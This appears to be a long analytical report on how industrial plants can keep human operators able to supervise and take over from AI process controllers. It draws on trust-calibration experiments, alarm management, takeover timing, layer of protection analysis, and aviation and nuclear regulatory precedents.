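The results partly confirmed the effect of faults on trust. In the first experiment, average trust was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with one that varied at random, but errors in the pump itself made no significant difference to overall trust. Some participants said afterwards that they hadn't been able to identify the errors.

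Jieun Lee didn't measure how much people monitored the automation, so her experiments don't test the finding that matters most here, that people who trust automation more watch it less. They also don't test how trust falls and recovers after a brief fault, because each faulty plant stayed faulty for the whole session.

### Measuring calibration from what operators do

Trust ratings may predict behaviour poorly, so a plant should measure the behaviour itself. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers usually test calibration by changing how trustworthy a tool is and measuring how much people rely on it. A plant can do this by inserting controller errors in its training simulator, as long as it also counts the good moves that operators override. In this invented example, two operators each see the same 1,000 controller moves, 100 of them bad.

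| | Accepted by A | Overridden by A | Accepted by B | Overridden by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 correct moves | 880 | 20 | 810 | 90 |
| 100 incorrect moves | 20 | 80 | 90 | 10 |

Both operators overrode 100 moves, so a log of override rates alone would show 10 percent for each. But Operator A overrode 80 percent of the bad moves (the hit rate), while Operator B overrode 10 percent. Operator A also overrode 20 of the 900 good moves, a false-override rate of 2.2 percent, while Operator B overrode 90, a rate of 10 percent. Operator B did no better than chance, being just as likely to override a good move as a bad one.

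Signal detection theory combines the two rates. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers ships supervised from shore, describes it as a way to evaluate calibration. The theory assumes that each move gives the operator some impression of being wrong, that bad moves give a stronger impression on average, and that the operator overrides any move whose impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from good and bad moves, in standard deviations:

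*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-override rate)*

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For Operator A, d′ is 0.84 − (−2.01) = 2.85. For Operator B, it is −1.28 − (−1.28) = 0. If an operator catches every bad move, z is infinite, so analysts often add half a move to each cell of the table before calculating.

Sensitivity measures how well an operator can tell good moves from bad, but not whether the operator's threshold is in the right place. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The next table compares three operators with the same sensitivity, counting the harm from one needless override as 1.

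| Operator with d′ of 2.85 | Bad moves caught | Good moves overridden | Total cost if a missed bad move costs 1 | Total cost if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides rarely | 50 | 2 | 52 | 5,002 |
| Operator A | 80 | 20 | 40 | 2,020 |
| Overrides readily | 95 | 102 | 107 | 602 |

Operator A has the best threshold of the three if missing a bad move and overriding a good one are equally harmful. But if missing a bad move is 100 times as harmful, Operator A relies on the controller too much, despite catching 80 percent of its errors. A manager who then pushed A to make fewer needless overrides would increase that overreliance.

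The plant should also calculate both rates separately for start-up, feed changes and steady running. If operators override more of the controller's good moves during start-up, or open more readings before accepting a move, their trust has probably changed.

A simulator session in which one move in ten is bad will probably measure operators' sensitivity better than their threshold for overriding, because people who expect errors tend to override more readily. Nobody formally accepts a move in closed-loop operation, so it has to count as accepted if the operator leaves it in place until it is too late to prevent its effect.

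### Training with failures

Researchers in Berlin have tested whether people rely on automation more sensibly after seeing it fail. Their participants, mostly engineering students, supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounds an alarm when something breaks, names the fault and recommends what to do. To check the diagnosis, participants have to click on individual readings, so the software records which ones they looked at.

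In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 students to use a diagnostic aid and warned all of them that it might fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. When it first missed a fault in the later test, 18 percent of the students who had seen misses in training failed to notice in time, compared with 80 percent of those who had only been warned. At the second miss, the figures were 18 and 22 percent, so one miss during the test helped the warned-only group about as much as the misses in training had helped the other group.

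The training didn't help with a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 percent of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look at the system any more often when there was no alarm. Muir and Moray had found that distrust spread between functions of one component, but in these two experiments it did not. A plant should therefore train operators on missed alarms, bad setpoints and false sensor readings, because practice with one may not help with the others.

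Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 88 students with an aid that diagnosed faults and carried out the repair once they confirmed the diagnosis. At the end of the session, 4.5 percent of those who had seen the aid fail at the start followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4 percent of those who hadn't. Trust lost in one failure took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even after their trust ratings had recovered, participants who had seen the early failure kept checking nearly all the readings they needed.

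Checking didn't always help. Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. A plant manager who looked only at a log of opened screens would have concluded that all five had checked carefully.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training can't prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are compatible with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some participants still followed wrong advice after seeing the aid fail. The results also cover only a few hours, and nobody knows whether the benefit would last through a year of correct moves by the controller. Neither experiment reports how often participants rejected correct diagnoses, so the training may have made them more suspicious of every diagnosis without making them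 better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

### Confidence displays, explanations and false alarms

Designers can also give operators better information about the controller. Lee and See advise them to aim for appropriate rather than greater trust, by showing how the automation has performed and how it reaches its results. Most of their evidence comes from outside process control. In one laboratory task, people gave more weight to reliable sources when the display used brightness to show reliability. Pilots who knew that a tool for predicting aircraft movements was imperfect divided their attention sensibly between it and the raw data. But pilots were also more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures, so a more informative display can increase operators' trust without bringing it closer to the automation's actual reliability.

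If a controller displays its confidence, that confidence must also be accurate. About 90 percent of the moves it labels 90 percent certain should turn out to be good. Engineers can check this from the log, but only for conditions the log includes. A controller that relied on the faulty level transmitter at Texas City might have displayed high confidence in a dangerous move.

*CRiDiT* (2026) shows users an estimate of their own trust next to a score for the system's trustworthiness, with warnings that depend on how well the two match. Its trial had 15 participants, five in each of three scenarios. All of them saw the cues, so the trial can't show whether the cues led people to rely on the system more sensibly.

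Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, say that false alarms commonly cause people to neglect automation. These false alarms often occur because designers ignore how rare the problem is when they set the alarm. Suppose a monitor checks an AI controller's moves, catches 99 percent of bad ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones. If one move in 1,000 is bad, then out of 100,000 moves it correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags 999. Only 9 percent of its alarms are real, so an operator who learns to ignore them is responding reasonably.

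If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent and the monitor then catches only 90 percent of bad moves, 47 percent of its alarms will be real. Operators would probably take these alarms more seriously, but the monitor would miss ten of every 100 bad moves instead of one. The change is worthwhile only if operators act on a large enough share of the remaining real alarms to make up for the nine lost. If they used to act on half of the 99 real alarms, they would have to act on at least 55 percent of the remaining 90.

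### Control rooms with an AI adviser

The most relevant recent experiments use the simulated formaldehyde plant that Amazu and colleagues described. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared chemical engineering students who had the AI adviser with those who did not, 47 students in all.

Students with the AI reacted and recovered faster, followed the operating procedures more accurately and reported less workload. The consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. According to the paper's abstract, the AI increased situation awareness, but students with the AI had lower awareness scores than those without it. The eye-tracking data are partly consistent with the lower scores, since students with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the written procedures.

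Students who said they trusted the AI more tended to react faster. Those who found its suggestions easier to understand scored higher on one measure of awareness, which weakly suggests that explanations help. But both findings are correlations, and some students may have found the explanations clearer because they understood the plant better.

None of this shows whether the students' trust was well calibrated. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested values as ideal and counted any departure from them as a student error. In terms of the two-by-two table, the experiment has only correct moves, so a student who accepted every suggestion without thinking would get a perfect score. To measure calibration, the researchers would have to make some suggestions wrong and count how many of those the students rejected.

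## Whether the operator can take over in time

An operator who watches a controller closely and trusts it about the right amount can still fail to prevent an accident, because the process may go wrong faster than a person can respond. A takeover starts when the operator notices a problem and ends when they have resumed manual control and stabilised the process. Before relying on takeovers, a plant's managers need to know how long a takeover takes and how much time the process allows.

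### Five steps and a deadline

The operator has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do and do it, and then the process needs time to respond. All five steps must fit within the process safety time, which runs from the start of a fault to a hazardous event if nobody and nothing acts. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate how much of that time remains when an alarm sounds:

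*time left = (value at which the hazard occurs − alarm setting) / rate of change*

They then check the answer in a dynamic simulation, because the rate of change rarely stays constant.

Noticing a problem can take longer than all the other steps in the operator's response combined. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) allows at least four hours for a problem that operators can find only on rounds made every four hours. An operator who approves a setpoint every 15 minutes has a reason to look at the unit at least that often. An operator who only supervises has no such prompt, so without an alarm there is no obvious limit on how long noticing could take.

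Bridges and colleagues allow five minutes for diagnosis and decision together if the alarm is unambiguous, the process is simple and the operator has a troubleshooting guide, and ten minutes if the process is complex. Some people also hesitate to take over at all. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing.

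### A slow tank and a fast compressor

The tank in this example comes from *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, guidance that the UK's Process Safety Leadership Group wrote after the 2005 Buncefield fuel depot explosion. Fuel enters at up to 1,100 cubic metres an hour, which raises the level by 2.43 metres an hour. Filling should stop at 19.2 metres. An alarm sounds at 19.6 metres, a second alarm on an independent device at 20.0, and the tank overflows at 20.4. The fuel takes about ten minutes to rise from each of these levels to the next, so the process safety time is about 30 minutes if a controller fails to stop the transfer at 19.2 metres.

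The compressor example comes from Akintoye and Harrow's study of a para-xylene plant. The compressor normally discharges gas at 62°C, with an alarm at 80°C and a design limit of 120°C. If a valve closes and cuts off the refrigerant upstream, the temperature climbs. Assuming it rises by 10°C a minute, the operator has four minutes between the alarm and the design limit. The step times below are also assumptions, except for the five minutes for diagnosis and decision.

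| Minutes | Tank, valve closed from the control room | Tank, valve closed by hand | Compressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Deciding | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Acting | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Process responding | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **13** | **7** |
| **Time left at the first alarm** | **20** | **20** | **4** |

If the gauge is working, a supervising operator can protect the tank even when someone has to walk to the valve. The first alarm and the filling controls use the same gauge, so if it sticks, the operator gets no warning until the independent alarm sounds at 20.0 metres, with ten minutes left. That is enough time to close a valve from the control room but not by hand.

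On the compressor, the operator finishes taking over three minutes too late. An operator who recognised the problem at once and diagnosed it in one minute instead of four would need exactly the four minutes available, with no margin for distraction. An interlock that trips the compressor at 100°C would act two minutes before the limit. Some compressor faults develop too fast for a person to intervene. In a surge, gas flows backwards through the machine within seconds, so plants fit automatic anti-surge valves.

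Experts disagree about how much time is enough. Akintoye and Harrow report that the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, a British engineering users' association's alarm guide, recommended 20 to 30 minutes for responding to a safety alarm. They found that three hazards on the para-xylene plant, including the compressor's, allowed far less. Bridges and colleagues consider more than five minutes enough for a response from the control room and more than ten enough for one in the plant, preferably with the response completed within half the process safety time. The tank's first alarm barely meets EEMUA's recommendation, and the compressor's alarm allows too little time by either standard.

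### What safety analysis credits an operator with

Plants usually use layer of protection analysis to decide whether they have enough protection. An analyst estimates how often a fault starts, then multiplies that rate by the probability that each independent layer fails to stop it. If a controller fails dangerously once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten and the interlock fails one time in 100, the accident happens about once in 10,000 years, or once in 1,000 years if the analyst doesn't count the operator as a layer.

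A plant may normally claim a failure probability no lower than 0.1 for an alarm and the operator who responds to it. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* says that a plant claiming to reduce risk by more than a factor of ten must treat the alarm, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system, which must meet much stricter requirements. In the total-risk formula, a claim of 0.1 assumes that p, the chance that the operator catches the hazard in time, is 0.9.

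The Process Safety Leadership Group's guidance sets conditions for the credit. The operating instructions should include the correct response, and operators should practise it. The alarm should have high priority, stand out from other alarms and clearly indicate the hazard. Someone must always be present and available to respond. The sensor and the means of acting must be independent of both the original fault and the other protection layers.

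Bridges and colleagues accept 0.1 on expert judgement alone only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit instructions, can act without other people and can see whether the action is working. Otherwise, they require a calculation or tests.

#### Sharing a sensor with the AI

An alarm no longer meets the independence condition if an AI controller reads the same transmitter, even if the alarm itself is unchanged. The Leadership Group advises plants to claim no risk reduction for an alarm that shares elements with the original fault, unless a more detailed analysis justifies it. A plant that replaces an operator's judgement with an AI controller should therefore trace every alarm the plant relies on back to its sensor.

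*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven analyses of fuel tanks in detail and found that some treated dependencies between causes and protection layers inconsistently. Some also split a cause into several parts and assumed the parts were independent, which could make accidents look unrealistically rare.

The operator can be a shared element too. Bridges and colleagues don't credit a person with correcting a situation that the same person's error started, since the tiredness or misunderstanding behind the error may still be there. If a supervisor gives the AI controller the wrong operating limits, the plant shouldn't count on that supervisor to catch the result. Bridges and colleagues also give no credit for diagnosing a novel fault. This matters for learned controllers, which can fail in ways that no procedure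 covers. With an independent alarm on the tank's level, the operator can stop the flow without knowing why the controller kept filling.

#### Supervising more units

An operator who is busy with one unit isn't available to another. Suppose one person supervises six units, and each needs 20 minutes of attention once per 12-hour shift, at a random time. When an alarm sounds on one unit, the operator has about a 14 percent chance of being busy with one of the other five. If a busy operator always responds too late and a free operator fails one time in ten, the overall failure probability is 1 − (0.9 × 0.86), or about 0.23. The alarm then reduces risk by a factor of just over four, instead of the ten it would achieve if the operator were always free.

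In practice, an operator can sometimes leave a less urgent job, so this overstates the loss for a slow tank. It understates the loss when one event disturbs several units at once.

#### Practising less

A controller that prevents most upsets also gives operators fewer real alarms to practise on. Bridges and colleagues offer a formula for the effect. It starts with an error probability of 0.0008 and multiplies it by factors for fatigue, procedures and other working conditions, and by a practice factor that is approximately

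*(250 / practices per year)^0.6*

A practice is either a drill or a real response by the same operator to the same alarm. Working at least 12 hours in a day multiplies the error probability by five. If everything else is normal, an operator on such shifts who practices responding to an alarm five times a year has a failure probability of about 0.04. With one practice a year, the probability is 0.11, and the plant may no longer claim the credit. The method belongs to a consultancy, and its figures look more precise than its rough categories justify, but it reveals an easily overlooked drawback of having fewer alarms. A plant whose controller halves the number of alarms may need to run more drills to keep the same credit.

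Drills are also the most direct evidence. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at plants in the US, Canada and Malaysia, in which a supervisor handed an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. No operator failed, and average times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. Three alarms on compressors or their oil systems took between 4.9 and 6.3 minutes.

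Those times suggest that the seven minutes assumed for the hypothetical compressor are realistic. But the card alerted the operator, so the drills tested every step except noticing the problem. They also tested most alarms only five or ten times, and it takes 29 successes in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that a failure probability is below 0.1. The companies argue that they can pool results from similar alarms. That seems reasonable for trained responses to clear alarms, but not for cases where an operator must work out that the AI is wrong.

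### Thirty minutes without an operator

Nuclear designers try not to depend on a quick takeover. Under a rule common in Europe, the safety analysis assumes that operators do nothing useful for thirty minutes after the first clear sign of an accident, so automatic systems must keep the reactor safe until then. The analysis for the EPR, a Franco-German reactor design, assumes that no one acts outside the control room for the first hour. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool the core for 72 hours without operator action. In the United States, a plant can rely on some earlier actions if it can show that crews complete them in time.

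These rules limit what a designer may assume, but operators can still act sooner. Bridges and colleagues cite nuclear data from 1983 suggesting that operators have a 90 percent chance of a correct diagnosis with ten minutes and a 99 percent chance with 40. The underlying figures rely heavily on expert judgement, but they show why designers want to give operators more time, since the extra half-hour removes nine out of ten wrong diagnoses.

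A process plant could apply a similar test to an AI controller. Engineers would make the controller fail in a simulator, leave the controls alone for 30 minutes and see whether the interlocks kept the unit safe. A unit that passed wouldn't need an operator to take over quickly. Thirty minutes may be stricter than necessary for a unit that can simply shut down. But a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, as do some chemical reactors, where the reaction continues after the feed stops.

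### Milford Haven and alarm floods

Operators can fail to take over successfully even when they have plenty of time. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, they had about five hours. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units and started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit. Operators tried to keep running the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

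The outlet valve on the debutaniser, one of the cracking unit's columns, was shut, but the control system showed it as open. The column filled with liquid, and its relief valves sent liquid to a drum in the flare system, which burns off waste gas. The refinery had earlier modified the drum's pumping system without assessing the consequences, and the drum could no longer empty fast enough. It overfilled, and liquid surged into a corroded outlet pipe, which broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The accident caused 26 minor injuries and about £48 million of damage, and it would probably have hurt many more people on a weekday.

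HSE's full 1997 investigation report found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, about one every two and a half seconds. The control system classed 87 percent of its alarms as high priority, so priority gave the operators almost no help in choosing what to look at. HSE's short summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, adds that the displays didn't provide the necessary overview of the process. Comparing what was entering the column with what was leaving would have exposed the problem, as it would have at Texas City eleven years later.

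The operators had been acting on a misunderstanding of the column's state for most of the day before the alarms of the last 11 minutes, so those alarms cannot explain the earlier hours. Fewer alarms would have made the misunderstanding easier to correct, but a display of flows into and out of the column might have prevented it.

Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) says the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, an alarm guide first published in 1999, adds material on remote sites, where supervisors may be far from the equipment. Limits on alarm load usually come from EEMUA 191 and ISA 18.2, the American alarm standard. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) uses both to define an alarm flood, which starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. Milford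 Haven's final alarm rate was about 25 times the rate that starts a flood.

Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, an article by a supplier of control systems, lists typical targets:

| Measure | Target | Act if |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator per hour | Below 12 | Above 18 |
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | 1 to 2 | Above 3 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Below 1% | Above 5% |
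| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Above 15% |

Even the target of 12 alarms an hour means one every five minutes. If every alarm needed the five minutes that Bridges and colleagues allow for a simple diagnosis and decision, the operator would have no time for anything else. The targets are therefore realistic only if most alarms need just a brief response. They also apply to each operator, so a supervisor whose units each produce ten alarms an hour is within the target with one unit but well past the level that calls for action with three.

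In a dissertation at the University of Southern Queensland, Hills found that the share of high-priority alarms at two companies averaged five to six times the standard limit. A plant with an acceptable average hourly alarm rate can also produce hundreds of alarms when its AI controller fails. A more useful test is to make the controller fail in a simulator and count the alarms in the first ten minutes. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out, and engineers can check each alarm from the test against that principle.

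### Which skills fade

Bainbridge predicted that operators who stopped controlling the process themselves would lose both manual and diagnostic skill. The best evidence comes from airline pilots, who spend most of a flight supervising automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off.

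The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they said they rarely practised. They made more frequent and more serious mistakes on mental tasks that automation normally handles, when they had to keep track of the aircraft's position without a map display, work out the next navigation step or recognise a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. This is a correlation in a small group, but it suggests that following what the automation does may help pilots keep the skills they need to fly without it.

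Manual flying skills can also fade without practice. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach manually in a simulator, and found that recent practice affected their precision more than their long-past flight school training. The two studies are compatible if the less practised pilots became less precise but remained competent.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from many kinds of task and found a similar difference, with physical skills lasting better than cognitive ones. After more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of training. The analysis included many people who had only just learned a task, so it may exaggerate the loss for an operator with 20 years' experience.

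Research on process control is thinner. According to Gawron's review, a 1997 article by Kaber and Endsley in *Process Safety Progress* listed the decay of manual skill among the effects of working out of the loop, but the review offers no measurements of it. Kluge and Frank (2014), in *Counteracting Skill Decay*, trained students to start up a simulated waste-water plant and tested them two weeks later. Refresher sessions in between helped them retain what they had learned. But an operator might go years between start-ups, and no comparable study seems to have followed experienced operators before and after their plant adopted an AI controller.

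The pilot results suggest that plant drills should go beyond the usual practice in steering the process by hand. Operators who can still move a valve smoothly may have forgotten how to tell a false reading from a real one, and manual practice wouldn't reveal that. A drill should also hide the controller's recommendations and ask the operator to explain where the process is heading.

### Air France 447

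The loss of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009 shows how a takeover can fail even when the pilots notice the problem immediately. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and a pilot took the controls within seconds. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

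According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet while losing speed. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to support it. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall or carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The airspeed readings had become valid again after about a minute, so the sensor fault was gone for most of the descent.

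The aircraft also gave the pilots misleading feedback. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected it as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose enough for the warning to start again. Bridges and colleagues won't accept the standard credit on expert judgement if operators can't tell whether their response is working. This crew was in a worse position, because the warning made the correct response seem wrong.

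The accident is weaker evidence that automation erodes skill than its frequent citation suggests. The BEA found that the two co-pilots had no training in manual handling at high altitude or in the unreliable-airspeed procedure at that height, so they may never have had the skill to lose. Bainbridge had a similar concern about later generations of operators. A plant that recruits operators after it installs an AI controller will have the same problem, and refresher training designed for their older colleagues won't solve it.

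### How many units one person can supervise

There is no well-supported maximum for process units. Research on robots offers a starting point called fan-out, from work by Olsen and Goodrich in 2003. If a machine can run unattended for a time N and then needs a person's attention for a time I, one person can in principle handle

*N / I + 1*

machines. A unit that runs for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention would allow 12 units per supervisor.

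That figure assumes that the units take turns and the supervisor switches between them instantly. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that drones spend waiting for their operator. The predicted number of drones fell by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators took time to realise that a drone needed attention. Even when the drones acted by themselves unless the operator objected, it fell by 36 percent. A 67 percent cut would reduce 12 units to about four, and a 36 percent cut would reduce them to seven or eight. Process units differ from drones in many ways, so these percentages shouldn't be applied directly to a plant, but the simple formula probably gives far too high a number there too.

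Removing approvals may also free less of the operator's attention than a plant expects. In *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2023) had 44 student novices carry out emergency procedures in a simulated nuclear control room. In one arrangement, the students had to approve or override each automated action. In the other, the automation went ahead unless they overrode it within a set time. The researchers expected the second arrangement to reduce workload, but students rated their workload at an average of 25 out of 100, compared with 22 when they approved each action. Time pressure was also rated higher in the second arrangement, at 28 compared with 19.

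The ratings varied widely between students, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the level of automation made little difference. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, reports two studies from the same research programme. Automation that went ahead unless the operator objected sometimes made people respond faster, but in some scenarios it increased their workload, particularly on simpler tasks. Operators still have to pay attention to the deadline for objecting, so a plant that gives each supervisor more units because approvals no longer take up time may overestimate the time saved.

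The worst hour matters more than the average one. The Milford Haven storm disturbed several units at once, and a power cut or a loss of cooling water could disturb every unit that an AI supervisor watches. If the units have identical controllers, a bad software update could also affect all of them on the same shift. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* describes a method, developed for HSE in 2001 and later extended to automated plant, that judges control-room staffing by whether it can cope with worst-case incidents. Nuclear regulators have likewise wanted to see crews handle difficult simulated events before allowing one crew to run several reactors.

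For a plant with six AI-controlled units, a suitable test would be a simulated power failure at night, with the smallest crew the roster allows and one person away from the control room. If the crew can stabilise only four units before the process safety time runs out on the others, the plant can fit the remaining two units with interlocks that make them safe automatically, or keep a second supervisor.

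## What regulators have accepted as grounds for less human intervention

Regulators have allowed less human intervention in several dangerous jobs, including landing airliners in fog and running nuclear reactors. None of the approved systems described here was a learned process controller. But the applicants had to answer the same question as a plant that wants fewer interventions, so the plant can compare its own case with the evidence they presented.

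### Landing in fog

On an ordinary instrument approach, a pilot who can't see the runway or its lights from about 200 feet up has to climb away. Automatic landing lets the autopilot carry on to the ground. Regulators allowed it in steps, each with a lower limit on how far a pilot can see along the runway. The traditional limits are roughly these:

| Category | Lowest visibility | What the pilot still does |
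|---|---|---|
| I | 1,800 feet | Sees the runway from 200 feet and lands |
| II | 1,200 feet | Sees the runway from 100 feet and lands |
| IIIa | 700 feet | Watches the autopilot land |
| IIIb | 150 feet | Watches it land and steer along the runway |

The FAA's *AC 120-28A* (1971), a circular on how airlines could get approval for Category IIIa, describes the progress up to then as a "gradual, conservative reduction in landing minimums". Besides the autopilot, the circular covers ground equipment, pilot training, operating procedures and maintenance, and it has an appendix on reliability testing. A later version, *Criteria for Approval of Category III Landing Weather Minima*, added Category IIIb.

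The central safety requirement in FAA's *AC 120-28D* (1999) is that the landing system must be able to finish the landing even if a redundant part fails below a set height, called the alert height. If the part fails above that height, the crew abandons the approach and climbs away. The rule does not rely on the pilot taking over quickly near the ground. At a typical approach speed an airliner descends about 12 feet a second, so from 100 feet the pilot has about eight seconds, too few to diagnose a fault and land by hand in fog.

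American certification criteria also set numerical limits on where an aircraft lands. Three errors may each occur no more than about once in a million landings: touching down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway, touching down more than 2,700 feet past it, and landing with a wheel more than 70 feet from the centreline.

Manufacturers simulate huge numbers of landings in varying winds and use a much smaller number of real ones to check the simulator. They rely on simulation because the limit for each kind of miss is one in a million landings, and by the rule of three, showing that with test flights alone would take three million landings without a miss. An airline new to the system has then typically had to make about 100 successful automatic landings of its own, to test whether its crews, maintenance and equipment achieve the performance already shown for the design. Even if all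 100 succeed, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3 percent, about 30,000 times the limit for each kind of miss.

The FAA has separate criteria for the aircraft and the operator. *AC 20-191* covers the aircraft, while the FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018) covers the operator, which has to maintain its authorisation as well as obtain it. A plant could likewise assess the controller and the site separately, because a supplier's record at other sites is evidence about the controller but only weak evidence about whether this site calibrates its transmitters.

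Airlines can also make their demonstration landings in clear weather, with a pilot who can see the runway and take over. The results still apply to landings in fog because the autopilot follows radio signals, so its task is much the same. An AI controller's record in steady running doesn't carry over to a start-up in that way, because the start-up changes the process it has to control.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

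The US Air Force began fitting an automatic ground-collision avoidance system to its F-16 fighters in 2014. Pilots sometimes black out in hard turns or lose track of the ground while concentrating on a target. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

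Its designers ranked three requirements: first do no harm, then don't get in the pilot's way, then prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots would stop trusting a system that interrupted low flying without good reason, and would switch it off. The system therefore waits until about a second and a half before a pull-up would be too late, by which time an alert pilot would normally have acted.

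By the early 2020s, its developers credited it with saving more than ten pilots. Like Waymo's replayed disengagements, each save is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, but that judgement is less doubtful for an unconscious pilot in a steep dive than for a car slowing for a pedestrian. An estimate of total risk would also need the rate of harmful or needless pull-ups, which the count of saves doesn't provide.

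This case gives only limited support for reducing human intervention, because the pilot still flies the aircraft and the machine intervenes only at the last moment. It resembles an interlock more than an AI controller that runs a furnace all day. It is good precedent for adding automatic protection on top of human control. In a plant, that could be a high-level trip that acts whether the operator or the AI is filling the tank. Engineers were flying early versions of the aircraft system in the 1980s, about three decades before it entered service.

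### Three operators for twelve reactors

NuScale designed a power station with up to 12 small reactors run from one control room. The US staffing rule covers at most two reactors per control room and requires five licensed operators for two. At that ratio, 12 reactors would need 30 operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first accepted six operators and then, in 2021, three.

NuScale's evidence came from trials in a control room simulator. Crews of six, and later of three, handled demanding scenarios in which several reactors needed attention. Observers measured the crews' workload and whether they finished the required tasks in time. NRC staff reviewed the method and the results.

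NuScale's safety analysis doesn't count on operators to do anything in the accidents the plant is designed to withstand, because the reactors shut down and cool themselves without pumps or outside power. The simulator tests therefore didn't have to show that operators will almost never make a mistake, which a few crews couldn't have shown. In terms of the total-risk formula, NuScale reduced F, the rate of hazards that only an operator can stop, so it could accept more uncertainty about p, the chance that the operator stops them.

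No NuScale station was operating when the NRC agreed to the smaller crew, so the NRC based its approval on design analysis and simulation. A crew that has watched 12 reactors run uneventfully for five years may behave differently from one that has just trained for a simulator trial.

### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that airlines need fewer pilots on long flights. This is closer to what plant managers want. European rules now require two pilots on all commercial jets. The manufacturers argue that cockpit automation already does most of the work in cruise. The test is whether having one pilot fly alone during that phase would be at least as safe as flying with two.

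Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for the agency, that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They started with a description of how two-pilot crews handle each kind of event, from a fuel leak to a bomb threat, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. Their evidence came from a survey of pilots, interviews with the industry and two simulator experiments.

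#### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) tested nine crews in Munich. Each crew flew two scenarios, and in both the captain left the cockpit to "rest" while the other pilot flew. In one, a passenger fell ill and got worse. In the other, one hydraulic system overheated and a second began losing fluid as soon as the captain came back.

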